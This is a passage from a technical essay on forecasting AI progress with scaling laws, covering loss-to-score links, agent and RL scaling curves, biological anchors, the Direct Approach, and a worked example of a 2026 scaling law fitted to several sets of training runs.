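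Lourie and colleagues are much less optimistic about predicting task scores from loss. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to classify.

Small choices in measurement also affected the results. On CoQA, which tests answering questions in conversation, models pretrained on one web dataset seemed to improve sooner than models pretrained on another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but later when they measured it on code. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another that used more answer choices.

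Apple's results probably differ partly because Apple used one training recipe, a dozen popular benchmarks and only models that scored clearly above chance. The 39% figure applies to a forecaster who picks a task without checking it first. A forecaster should therefore plot past scores on the task before trusting either route, and abandon the extrapolation if there is no clear trend.

Errors in the scaling law matter too, especially if it was fitted to very small models. *Small-Scale Experiments* fitted laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters. With 4 training configurations per model size, no law was visible, and the fit became accurate only with 256. Even then, the paper advises against relying on the extrapolated loss, because small errors compound.

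### Early forecasts and the models of 2026

Ruan's team used about 100 public models to avoid the cost of training new ones. Across 77 pretrained models from 21 families, a single measure of general ability explained nearly 80% of the variation in benchmark scores, and three measures explained about 97%. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, the team accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, carrying out multi-step tasks with tools. They also registered their fitted laws in advance so that others could check them against future models.

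This method calculates ability from simple benchmarks, and models have since come close to the maximum score on several of them. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU contain errors, which puts the practical limit near 93%. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Such a benchmark can hardly distinguish between 2026 models, so a forecaster would need to rebuild the ability measure from harder tests. The direct formula also needs changing so that its ceiling is below 100%.

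In February 2025, Pimpale's team compared six ways of forecasting the best score on a benchmark. Each method started from either training compute or release date and predicted the score directly, through a chatbot's Elo rating (based on which of two answers users prefer), or through an overall measure of benchmark performance. The team tested each method on 38 models by fitting it to older ones and predicting newer ones. The table shows the typical error in percentage points.

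| Route to the score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through overall benchmark performance | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best two methods used the release date and ignored compute, presumably because a date also captures improvements in algorithms. This is awkward for someone who wants to condition on a scaling law. A forecast based on dates has no compute term in which to put the new law, while the forecasts based on compute were less accurate. (The tests covered only a few leading models, so the ranking is itself uncertain.)

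The team then used the route from date to Elo to score for three agent benchmarks. For January 2026 they predicted:

- **SWE-bench Verified** (fixing real software bugs): 54% with a simple set of tools, and 87% with the best available setup.
- **Cybench** (cybersecurity exercises): 55% and 66%.
- **RE-Bench** (machine-learning research engineering): a score of 0.73 with a simple setup.

Mentat's *The benchmark ceiling* gives Anthropic's figure of 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. This suggests that the higher forecast, 87% for January, was a much better guide than the lower one, which was for a deliberately basic setup. It doesn't settle whether 87% was right for January, because it isn't a result from that month. Mythos failed on 6% of the tasks, less than half the 13% implied by the higher forecast. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might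 be too conservative because it left out the growing use of compute at inference.

Forecasts based on the trend before 2024 had a larger problem, because progress then sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and developers turned to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed for much of that period. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Even a scaling law that predicted pretraining loss perfectly would have missed most of that progress.

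### Laws that predict a score

Laws for reinforcement learning and agents usually predict a score from the start, so they need no link from loss. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, the 2025 study known as ScaleRL, uses a curve of this form:

S(C) = S₀ + (S_max − S₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^β)

S₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, S_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that gives half of the possible gain, and β sets how steep the rise is. A better method could lower C_mid, raise S_max, or both. Lowering C_mid works like a compute-equivalent gain and moves the curve left. Raising S_max lets the model reach scores that no amount of compute would have given it before. A forecaster needs to know which of these a new law changes, but often can't tell from runs that stay far below the ceiling.

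Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *EdgeBench*, found almost the same curve for agents learning on the job. Their team at ByteDance built 134 tasks in areas such as software, science, formal mathematics and games. Human experts needed 57 hours for a task on average. Five models worked on each task for 12 hours, three times over, and could submit work and get feedback as they went. In total the study covers about 38,000 hours of agent time. The average best score after t hours follows

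S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

with an R² of at least 0.997 for every model. Using only the first 6.5 hours, the curve predicted the remaining hours to within about one point. That is an extrapolation of less than twofold, similar to the range over which the reinforcement-learning curves are reliable. Longer runs also fitted well, although the 72-hour ones covered only 18 tasks and two models.

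The researchers explain the shape by treating a task as a network of smaller steps, where solving one step helps with its neighbours. Progress is fastest when the agent has solved about half the steps, because it then has many results to build on and many steps left to solve. The curve is an average over many tasks. On a single task, an agent may make no progress for hours and then improve suddenly.

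The ceiling is less certain than the fit suggests. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points compared with 0.39, and such curves can level off at different heights. Zhu and colleagues treat S_max as a description of the range they tested and don't claim it is an absolute limit.

These scores show how a ceiling affects comparisons between models:

| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours |
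|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 48.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 44.5 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 36.5 | 39.3 |

GPT-5.4 took 12 hours to reach the score that Claude Opus 4.8 reached in two, so at that score, using the newer model was equivalent to a sixfold increase in time. But a rough fit to GPT-5.4's scores suggests that they level off at about 45 points. If so, GPT-5.4 would never reach the 48 points that Opus 4.8 had after six hours, and the equivalent increase in time would be infinite. Forecasters who use compute-equivalent gains with scaling laws that level off should state the score at which they compare the models.

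The study also reports that agents' learning speed, measured as the points gained in two hours on 18 tasks where the models began at similar levels, has doubled about every three months since September 2025. This trend can't continue for long because scores can't exceed 100. Forecasting how t_mid and S_max change from one model to the next would be safer.

### Adding a new resource to the budget

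A scaling law for a new resource adds to the pretraining law rather than replacing it. The developer now has one more resource to buy, and the forecaster has to work out how much of the budget will go to it. As with model size and data in section 2, the best split is the one where the last dollar spent on each resource gives the same improvement.

For an S-shaped law without a starting score, 1% more of the resource raises the score by about β(1 − S/S_max)%. With β = 1, that is 0.5% when the score is at half its ceiling and 0.1% when it is at 90%. Spending should therefore move elsewhere as the score approaches the ceiling.

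As an example, suppose that pretraining sets the ceiling for reinforcement learning, and that 1% more pretraining compute raises this ceiling by ε%. The best split is then

C_RL / C_pre = β(1 − S/S_max) / ε

With invented values of β = 1, ε = 0.1, C_mid = 5 and a total budget of 100 units, the developer should use 48 units for reinforcement learning and 52 for pretraining. The score is then at 91% of its ceiling. If the budget grows to 1,000 units and C_mid stays the same, reinforcement learning gets 198 units, or 20%, because the score is already close to its ceiling and the developer can raise the ceiling only by pretraining a better model.

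If C_mid grows in proportion to the budget, perhaps because larger models take more compute to run while they practise, the share stays at 48%. So the forecaster needs to know how the new law's constants change with model size, which a paper that studies only one model can't show. Still, keeping the 48% share at the larger budget when 20% is best lowers the final score by only about 3%.

Inference compute works similarly. Krajewski's team gives a law for the chance that at least one of k attempts at a programming problem succeeds:

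log(−log Q) = log A + α·log C + β·log k + δ·log C·log k

They fitted it to at most 32 attempts and 6 × 10^21 FLOP of training, and the average error on held-out results was 2.8 points. The last term is there because extra attempts help well-trained models more. If the cost of an attempt is fixed, the best ratio of inference spending to training spending is

(β + δ·log C) / (α + δ·log k)

The numerator is the percentage change in −log Q from 1% more attempts, and the denominator is the percentage change from 1% more training. In practice, a larger model also uses more compute per attempt, which favours a smaller model, as in section 5.

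Giving an agent more time on one attempt is different from giving it more attempts. On 17 of the EdgeBench tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in one continuous 12-hour run, while the best of six separate two-hour runs scored 36.1. Applying a scaling law for repeated sampling to an agent's working time would miss this difference, which comes from what the agent learns during the run.

### Perplexity as a measure of capability

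In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use pretraining loss, or equivalently perplexity, as a common measure of progress. Developers would agree not to cross limits based on perplexity and other measurements until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

OpenAI measures this loss on its own code. It reports major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics at losses below 0.8, and says that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematical results. It expects further large changes between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. A forecaster needs a stronger link than this, one that predicts scores from loss. The losses and the abilities also changed over the same years, and there are too few models to tell how closely the abilities depend on the loss.

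Comparing losses across companies is also difficult. Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, and could compare it directly with OpenAI's models because it used the same test text and tokenizer. Most companies can't make that comparison. thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI's own series may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling law and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan sees as a problem for any limit based on loss. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives the figures behind this argument in *Anthropic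 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The scores are from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. At that rate, o3 should have gained less than one point over GPT-4o, because its loss was only 0.002 lower, but it scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 at almost the same loss.

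This is strong evidence that loss is not a complete measure of capability. It doesn't contradict the finding that models pretrained on the same data have equal abilities when their losses are equal. Forecasters can still use loss to represent the pretrained model if they add a separate estimate for reinforcement learning and inference.

Raw compute would be no better as a single measure. IT之家 also reports Kaplan as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, which is under a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model.

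Kaplan also argues that developers could easily game a limit on loss, and that such a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The alternatives in the reply include testing capabilities after all training is complete and testing directly whether a model can evade monitoring.

OpenAI acknowledges most of these weaknesses and adds that nobody knows the floor of its loss scale. The floor matters a lot for forecasting. If the reducible loss falls with compute at the rate in the 2024 refit, which may not hold for OpenAI's text, going from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70 takes 4.4 times as much effective compute with a floor of 0.50 and about 80 times as much with a floor of 0.65.

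## Why the same law can move forecast dates in either direction

A new scaling law can bring a forecast date forward or push it back, depending on which milestone the forecast uses. Some forecasts predict when models will reach a certain loss, while others predict when they will reach a certain size or amount of training data. Chinchilla lowered the compute needed to reach any given loss, but it also required more data per parameter. In 2022, people who agreed about the law therefore drew opposite conclusions about dates.

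### One forecast with three possible targets

Suppose a forecaster starts from PaLM in April 2022 and expects training compute, C, to grow fivefold a year. Under the old split, model size grows as C^0.73 from PaLM's 540 billion parameters, and data grows as C^0.27 from its 780 billion tokens. After four years, the largest run has 59 trillion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens, and the 2024 refit predicts a loss of 1.874 nats. The forecaster believes this model will have the capability of interest.

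With the old split, the forecast date is the same whether the target is model size, data or loss, because developers reach all three after four years. The table shows what happens if they immediately switch to the refit's best split.

| Held fixed | Target | Years after PaLM | Change in date | Model at that date | Its loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.874 nats | 2.6 | 1.4 years earlier | 1.3 trillion parameters, 21 trillion tokens | 1.874 |
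| Model size | 59 trillion parameters | 7.2 | 3.2 years later | 59 trillion parameters, 780 trillion tokens | 1.832 |
| Training data | 4.4 trillion tokens | 0.6 | 3.4 years earlier | 257 billion parameters, 4.4 trillion tokens | 1.918 |

Three short formulas give the changes:

delay with fixed size = log k / (g·a)

advance with fixed data = log k / (g·b)

advance with fixed loss = log(gain) / g

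Here k is how many times too large the old model is for its budget (14 in this case), and the gain is the compute-equivalent gain from section 6 (9.4). Compute grows by g = 0.70 orders of magnitude a year, and the refit's exponents for size and data are a = 0.513 and b = 0.487. If models should instead be larger under a new law, k would be below 1 and the first two changes would reverse. The gain can't fall below 1 when both splits are evaluated under the new law, so a better split alone never delays a fixed-loss forecast.

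If capability depends on loss, only the fixed-loss forecaster is still predicting when a model as capable as the one they originally had in mind will arrive. The fixed-size forecaster is now predicting the arrival of a much better model, and the fixed-data forecaster that of a worse one. Size can still be the right target for other questions, such as when models will need more than a certain amount of memory.

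### Biological anchors

The best-known forecast with a fixed model size is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, and then estimated when a developer could afford that much.

There are six estimates, or anchors. As Epoch AI summarises them, one uses all the computation that evolution has performed since the first neurons, and another uses what a human brain performs while growing up. A third uses the size of the genome. The remaining three, to which Cotra gives the most weight, combine the brain's processing power with a scaling law:

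1. The brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. Cotra allows a transformative model ten times as many, because current designs are probably less refined.
2. Existing networks suggest about 30 operations per parameter per second at human speed. The model therefore has about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.
3. A scaling law gives the number of training examples for a model of that size.
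4. Multiplying everything gives the training compute.

In Cotra's notation, the result is

training compute = F × H × K·P^α

F is the number of operations per subjective second (a second at human speed), P is the number of parameters, and K·P^α is the number of training examples. H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. Cotra considered values of H from one second to several years. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so H accounts for most of the range in the median estimates, from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. The full report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

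Cotra's forecast uses the scaling law only in step 3, after setting the model's size based on the human brain. Her central value for α was 0.8. Chinchilla implies a value of about 1, so a model of the same size needs more data, and the forecast date becomes later.

Readers noticed this as soon as the Chinchilla paper came out. In the comments on a post by the blogger nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Jacob Hilton calculated that a model 100,000 times larger than current ones would need ten times more training compute than Cotra had estimated, since 100,000^0.2 is 10. Hilton thought this would move the forecast date a few years later. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the paper should shorten timelines overall, because any level of performance now took less compute than people had thought.

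nostalgebraist agreed with both. Chinchilla ought to bring transformative AI closer, but it lengthens the biological-anchors forecast, which is "always waiting for its 'sufficiently expensive model'" however good cheaper models become. The effect on that forecast is also smaller than Hilton's calculation suggests, because Cotra had already given substantial weight to exponents of 1 or more.

The same argument came up when Cotra moved the median forecast to about 2040 later in 2022. The revision shortened timelines overall, but Cotra counted Chinchilla as a reason to expect higher data requirements. One reader objected that developers could still train models the old way, so discovering a better way could only make the date earlier. Another replied that this was true for a fixed loss. But if the target is a well-trained model of a fixed size, and such a model turns out to need more data, the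 date moves later.

A new scaling law doesn't make any existing method worse, so it doesn't reduce what developers can build. It can still justify a later forecast if the forecaster was confident in their estimate of the brain's size and took the data requirement only from the old law. They had expected a brain-sized model to be well trained on relatively little data, and the new law shows that it would need more.

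The direction depends mainly on whether the brain's size is a good target for a model's size. Evolution faced different tradeoffs from an AI developer. More training data for an animal means a longer childhood, which is dangerous, while a developer can often collect more text. The brain may therefore be larger than a compute-optimal system with the same abilities, and trained on less data. Kokotajlo concluded that Chinchilla should also lower the estimate of how many parameters a transformative model needs. In the example above, lowering the size target from 59 trillion parameters to 1.3 trillion turns a delay of 3.2 years into an advance of 1.4 years.

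According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), two later forecasting models, Davidson's model of AI takeoff and Epoch AI's GATE, also use Cotra's method to set the compute requirement. A forecaster who updates either of them for a new scaling law therefore has to decide whether to keep the AI system's size fixed.

### Which inputs were wrong

In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviewed Cotra's 2020 forecast, whose median in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible. It drew on John Crox's comparison of the forecast's inputs with later data from Epoch AI. Cotra had been roughly right about spending and the price of compute, but had left out the growing length of training runs. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress.

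| Input | Cotra's yearly growth | Epoch AI's later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute (all inputs combined) | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Cotra based the estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model, had halved every 16 months. Cotra then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, and wrote that this was the least-researched input. Astral Codex Ten cites later evidence that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet. Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's 2023 version of the model and got a predicted date of 2030.

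The choice of anchor matters less. Using only the anchor based on a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the result, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out.

By a rough calculation, the growth rate mattered at least five times as much as the Chinchilla correction. Astral Codex Ten puts the distance to be covered at about twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute. That takes 21.6 years at a constant 3.6-fold a year and 11.7 years at 10.7-fold, a difference of about ten years. Raising the compute requirement tenfold, as in Hilton's example, adds 1.8 years at the slower rate and one year at the faster rate.

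Chinchilla also counts as algorithmic progress, so a forecaster who includes only the higher compute requirement will move the date back too far.

The growth rate is still uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates it at 16- to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025, well above the estimates in section 6. This figure measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls, and it includes training after pretraining, so it can't directly replace Cotra's input.

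### The Direct Approach

A forecaster can avoid the brain comparison by choosing a target loss. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) introduced the Direct Approach, in which the target is the loss at which an expert can no longer easily tell a model's writing from a human's. The method assumes that a model whose scientific papers are indistinguishable from those of human scientists is at least as good at science as they are.

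If the scaling law's irreducible loss, E, is the true unpredictability of human text, then the reducible loss, R, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real ones. On average, each token then gives an ideal judge R nats of evidence about whether a human or the model wrote the text.

A judge who starts at 50:50 and stops at 90% confidence needs ln 9, or 2.2 nats, in favour of one answer. One time in ten, that answer is wrong, so the average net evidence when the judge stops is 0.8 × 2.2 = 1.76 nats. People also notice less than an ideal judge would. If they need s times as much text, then

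tokens needed = 1.76 × s / R

Epoch AI published a forecast of dates based on this method. Its default range for the number of tokens needed is 2,000 to 222,000, chosen with the length of a scientific paper in mind, and its median for s is 53. Both came from internal polls. The middle of the token range on a log scale is about 21,000, which requires a reducible loss of 0.0044 nats. Training the compute-optimal model with that loss takes about 10^35 FLOP with the published Chinchilla coefficients and about 3 × 10^32 FLOP with the 2024 refit.

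Barnett and Besiroglu treat such figures as upper bounds, because a model can be competent without being indistinguishable from a person. For example, a program can play excellent Go in a style that no human would use. Epoch AI therefore moves its compute estimates down towards 10^25 FLOP and compares them with projections of spending, hardware and algorithmic progress. The forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084.

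In May 2024, Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* tested how these dates change with other inputs. The interactive version gave a median of 2033 at the time.

| Change to the inputs | Median date |
|---|---|
| None | 2033 |
| Range for s of 5 to 100, instead of 6.6 to 433 | 2039 |
| Range for s of 2 to 5 | 2076 |
| Ten times as much text needed to tell model from human | 2057 |

The dates are this sensitive because the reducible loss falls slowly with compute. Requiring ten times as much text means cutting R tenfold, which takes about 3 million times the compute under the published coefficients and 400,000 times under the refit. Moving the inputs the other way had less effect, since the model already incorporates the fact that runs of about 10^25 FLOP hadn't produced transformative AI.

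Convergence Analysis also reran Epoch AI's code with the refitted law. The median date for transformative AI moved from 2054 to 2044, and the probability of its arrival by 2030 rose from 10% to 19%. The median compute requirement fell from about 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP. The code used different assumptions from the interactive version, so the ten-year shift is more informative than either date.

The refit brings the date forward because its reducible loss falls faster with compute. It also raises the irreducible loss, E, by 0.12 nats, but this doesn't affect the Direct Approach, whose target is a distance from E. A forecast that targets a total loss of 1.85 nats moves the other way. Reaching that loss takes about 8 × 10^24 FLOP under the published coefficients and 4 × 10^27 under the refit, or 460 times as much. If compute grows fivefold a year, the refit delays that forecast by almost four years,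 about as much as it brings forward the date for the 21,000-token target.

If the fixed loss target came from a benchmark score, the forecaster should also refit the link between loss and score (section 7), and most of the apparent delay will disappear. If the target was set as a distance from human text, it should change with the new value of E.

The Direct Approach depends heavily on an accurate estimate of E. The refit's standard error for E is 0.03 nats, about seven times the target of 0.0044. If the true E were 0.03 lower than the fitted value, a model that seemed to have reached the target would be 0.034 nats from human text, and people could identify its text as model-written after about 2,700 tokens instead of 21,000. Barnett and Besiroglu describe their estimates as highly speculative and list the form of the scaling law, its coefficients and the required length of text among the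 main uncertainties. They propose measuring s by paying volunteers to identify model-written text, which would improve the estimate of s but not of E.

Epoch AI represents uncertainty in the law by giving α and β separate normal distributions, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, which widens the range further. A tenfold cut in R takes about 60 million times the compute if both are one standard deviation low, and about 400,000 times if both are one standard deviation high. Drawing complete sets of coefficients, as in section 3, would avoid combinations inconsistent with the original training runs.

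### Using data as the biological target

Nardo points out that Chinchilla would affect biological anchors differently if they fixed the amount of data instead of the model size. That amount could be either the number of words a person experiences in a lifetime or the number that a person's ancestors experienced over human evolution.

For the lifetime figure, Nardo assumes 100,000 words a day, two tokens per word and 50 years, and gives the result as 5.48 million tokens. The correct product is 3.65 billion:

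100,000 × 2 × 365 × 50 = 3,650,000,000

The evolutionary figure uses 2 million years instead of 50 and correctly comes to 146 trillion tokens. Both are meant as upper limits.

The historical trends in section 4 reach both the evolutionary target for data and Cotra's target of 3 × 10^14 parameters in early 2030. Under the Chinchilla lines, with the corrected intercept, data reaches its target two and a half years earlier, in mid-2027, and model size reaches its target three years later, in early 2033. The same law and the same projection of compute could therefore move a forecast in either direction, depending only on which biological number the forecaster chose.

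The lifetime figure gives no future date, because models passed it years ago. Nardo's trend line for training data was already at 7.6 billion tokens in January 2018, about twice the corrected figure. The Qwen3 models of 2025 trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 10,000 lifetimes of words. Since models did not become transformative when they passed the figure, it is better evidence of how inefficiently they learn than of when they will match people.

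### Untied shoelaces

Nardo sees this inefficiency as a reason to expect faster progress. Under the Kaplan law, models seemed limited mainly by their number of parameters. The brain has far more parameters than any model of the time, so it gave no reason to think models could use their parameters much better. Under the Chinchilla law, models are also limited by data, and the brain shows that a system can learn from far less of it.

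When a commenter questioned this, Nardo replied with an analogy. A friend runs the first half of a marathon in an hour and a half, and you expect her to finish in four hours. Then you hear that her shoelaces have been untied the whole time. You should now expect a faster finish, because her first half is more impressive than it seemed and she may tie them for the second half. If you hadn't known her halfway time, the same news would have made you expect a slower finish.

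The commenter, Felix Hofstätter, had argued that new ideas are harder to count on than more compute. If progress depends on improving data efficiency once text runs out, Chinchilla might lengthen timelines. Another commenter, Paradiddle, objected that research, unlike tying a shoelace, can stall for years because nobody has the necessary idea.

These objections reduce how much the analogy should move a forecast, but they don't refute the analogy. Learning that a model performs well despite a handicap raises our estimate of the best performance it could reach. The date depends on when somebody removes the handicap, which the law doesn't help predict. It was also already known in 2022 that people learn from less text than language models do.

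The value of better data efficiency also depends less on the scaling law than Nardo's argument implies. Suppose a new method learns as much from one token as the old method did from ten. Under any law that depends only on parameter count and training tokens, including Kaplan and Chinchilla, this has the same effect as multiplying the compute budget by ten, if the developer can rebalance model size and data. The advantage is larger only when text is scarce, because the developer then can't use extra compute to train on more data. Chinchilla strengthens Nardo's case mainly because developers who follow it run short of text sooner.

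So far, developers have mostly met the need for data by using more of it, and Qwen3's dataset is 120 times as large as GPT-3's. This is weak evidence against fast improvement in data efficiency, since text was still available and low serving costs gave developers another reason to use a lot of it. A University of Chicago team found, in work published by Epoch AI, that the largest past algorithmic advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and test. If that also holds for data efficiency, new ideas won't easily replace growth in compute.

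The shoelaces argument seems to justify widening the early side of a forecast a little. Even that could be double counting if the forecast already includes a trend of algorithmic progress (section 6).

### Data-rich and data-poor tasks

A new law can also change the order in which a forecaster expects AI to master tasks. Nardo argues that if data matters more than people thought, AI should advance sooner on tasks with plenty of data relative to tasks with little. For example, a developer can generate endless problems in elementary mathematics but not in high-school biology, both subjects in the MMLU benchmark.

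Software fits this prediction because there is a lot of public code. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI systems can now often complete very large software tasks, especially those that need few new ideas and can be checked easily and with few resources. This suggests a different explanation, that AI improves quickly at tasks when a computer can check the answer. Developers can then use reinforcement learning, which needs a reliable score more than a large collection of human examples.

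Nardo's mathematics example doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because a developer can generate useful mathematics problems only if the answers are easy to check. A better test would compare a field with a lot of writing but no clear right answers, such as literary criticism, with one that has little writing but exact checks, such as proofs in a formal language. If checking matters more, AI should improve faster at the formal proofs, despite having less data.

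The Chinchilla law is weak evidence about either field. It describes average loss on a broad mixture of text, and a model can learn much of what it needs for one subject from writing about others. Predicting progress in biology would require a separate law fitted to performance on biology questions (section 7).

Nardo also worried that AI would learn to do capabilities research well before it learned to do alignment research, because the capabilities literature is many orders of magnitude larger. Nardo suggested compiling and expanding a dataset of alignment research to narrow the gap. That would help if the main obstacle is a shortage of text, but much less if it is the difficulty of checking whether an alignment proposal works. In that case, better ways of testing proposals would matter more.

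## Worked example: a law published in August 2026

In August 2026, Videau and colleagues at Meta published a law that adds one coefficient to the Chinchilla formula. They call it the Skaling law:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

The scaling law published in August 2026 is a good example because it changes both the predicted loss and the best split of compute between model size and data, and because other teams have fitted the same formula to their own training runs.

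### What the exponent k does

The sum in brackets has the same form as the two Chinchilla penalties for limited size and limited data. When k = 1, the Skaling law is the Chinchilla law. The Kaplan law also raises a sum to a power, but that power is tied to the exponents for size and data. The Skaling law combines Kaplan's outer power with Chinchilla's independent exponents.

In every fit so far, k is below 1, so model size and data reinforce each other. More text shrinks the sum, and a power below 1 is steeper for small sums, so extra parameters help more. In the Chinchilla fit to the first grid of runs described below, doubling a 1-billion-parameter model lowers the loss by 0.030 regardless of how much text it has. In the Skaling fit to the same runs, doubling the model lowers the loss by 0.029 with 10 billion tokens and by 0.047 with 500 billion.

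Videau's team looked for this interaction before choosing a formula. They estimated the slopes of the loss surface from neighbouring runs and found that, across the whole grid, the benefit of a larger model depended on the amount of data. No formula that only adds a size term to a data term can reproduce this dependence. An extra term containing both N and D could reproduce it, but its coefficient would have to be negative, and the formula would then predict that enlarging a very large model with little data makes it worse.

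The exponent k does not affect the formulas for the best split, N* and D*, in section 2. Raising positive numbers to a positive power keeps them in the same order, so the split with the smallest sum also has the lowest loss. The recommended split still changes because fitting the new formula gives different values of A, B, α and β.

### The runs and the held-out errors

The first grid comes from *Predictable Scale*, for which Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained about 1,000 models. They released the results to support their own nine-coefficient law, Farseer. Videau's team used 404 of these runs, with models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters trained on 1 to 512 billion tokens. They fitted the laws to 302 runs and held out the largest models and the longest runs. They also tested the laws on seven runs that used both larger models, up to 25 billion parameters, and more data than any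 run in the fit.

Meta trained the second grid itself. It has 134 runs (125 according to an appendix) of models with 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters, plus three larger runs for testing. The training text was 60% web pages, 30% code and 10% mathematics.

The table shows the average percentage error of each law.

| Test | Farseer grid, Chinchilla | Farseer grid, Skaling | Meta's grid, Chinchilla | Meta's grid, Skaling |
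|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the fitted range | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Larger models | 1.48 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| More data | 1.98 | 0.88 | 1.44 | 0.58 |
| Larger models and more data | 2.46 | 2.31 | 5.17 | 0.70 |

The Skaling law performs best in every test, but the last row matters most to a forecaster, and there the size of the improvement depends on the grid. The new law is seven times more accurate on Meta's grid, though that result is based on only three runs, and barely more accurate on the Farseer grid.

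In another test, the team held out the 112 Farseer runs with the most compute at each of 14 ratios of tokens to parameters. The average error was 0.60% for the Skaling law, 0.99% for a separate power law for each ratio, and 2.34% for Chinchilla.

Fitting the Skaling law also takes fewer compute-heavy runs. Videau's team refitted both laws to an L-shaped part of each grid: small models trained on varying amounts of text, and models of varying size trained on little text. These runs used about a tenth of the Farseer grid's compute and about a fifth of Meta's. The Skaling law's errors stayed below 1.6% on every test, while Chinchilla's rose to 10% and 15% on the largest runs.

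Later the same month, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) tested both laws independently in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*. Working for a European project that builds open language models, they fitted the laws to models with 48 million to 983 million parameters, then predicted the losses of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The typical error was 0.0056 nats for the Skaling law and 0.0174 nats for Chinchilla. Their k of 0.41 matches the value from the Farseer grid.

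The new law's advantage doesn't hold on every dataset. On the data that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered from DeepMind's plot, Videau's team got k = 0.77, which is much closer to the Chinchilla law. On that data, the new law was slightly worse at predicting larger models and slightly better at predicting longer runs.

### The fitted coefficients

| Runs and law | A | B | α | β | k | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
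| Farseer grid, Chinchilla | 48 | 110 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Farseer grid, Skaling | 290 | 6,000 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Meta's grid, Chinchilla | 500 | 710 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Meta's grid, Skaling | 5.3 million | 7.1 million | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 1.14 |
| OpenEuroLLM, Chinchilla | 208.5 | 528.7 | 0.2807 | 0.2534 | 1 | 1.418 |
| OpenEuroLLM, Skaling | 23,430 | 4,630 | 0.491 | 0.3496 | 0.4105 | 1.03 |

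Meta's paper rounds its coefficients to two digits, so every projection from them is approximate. As with the Chinchilla law (section 2), coefficients from different fits can't be mixed.

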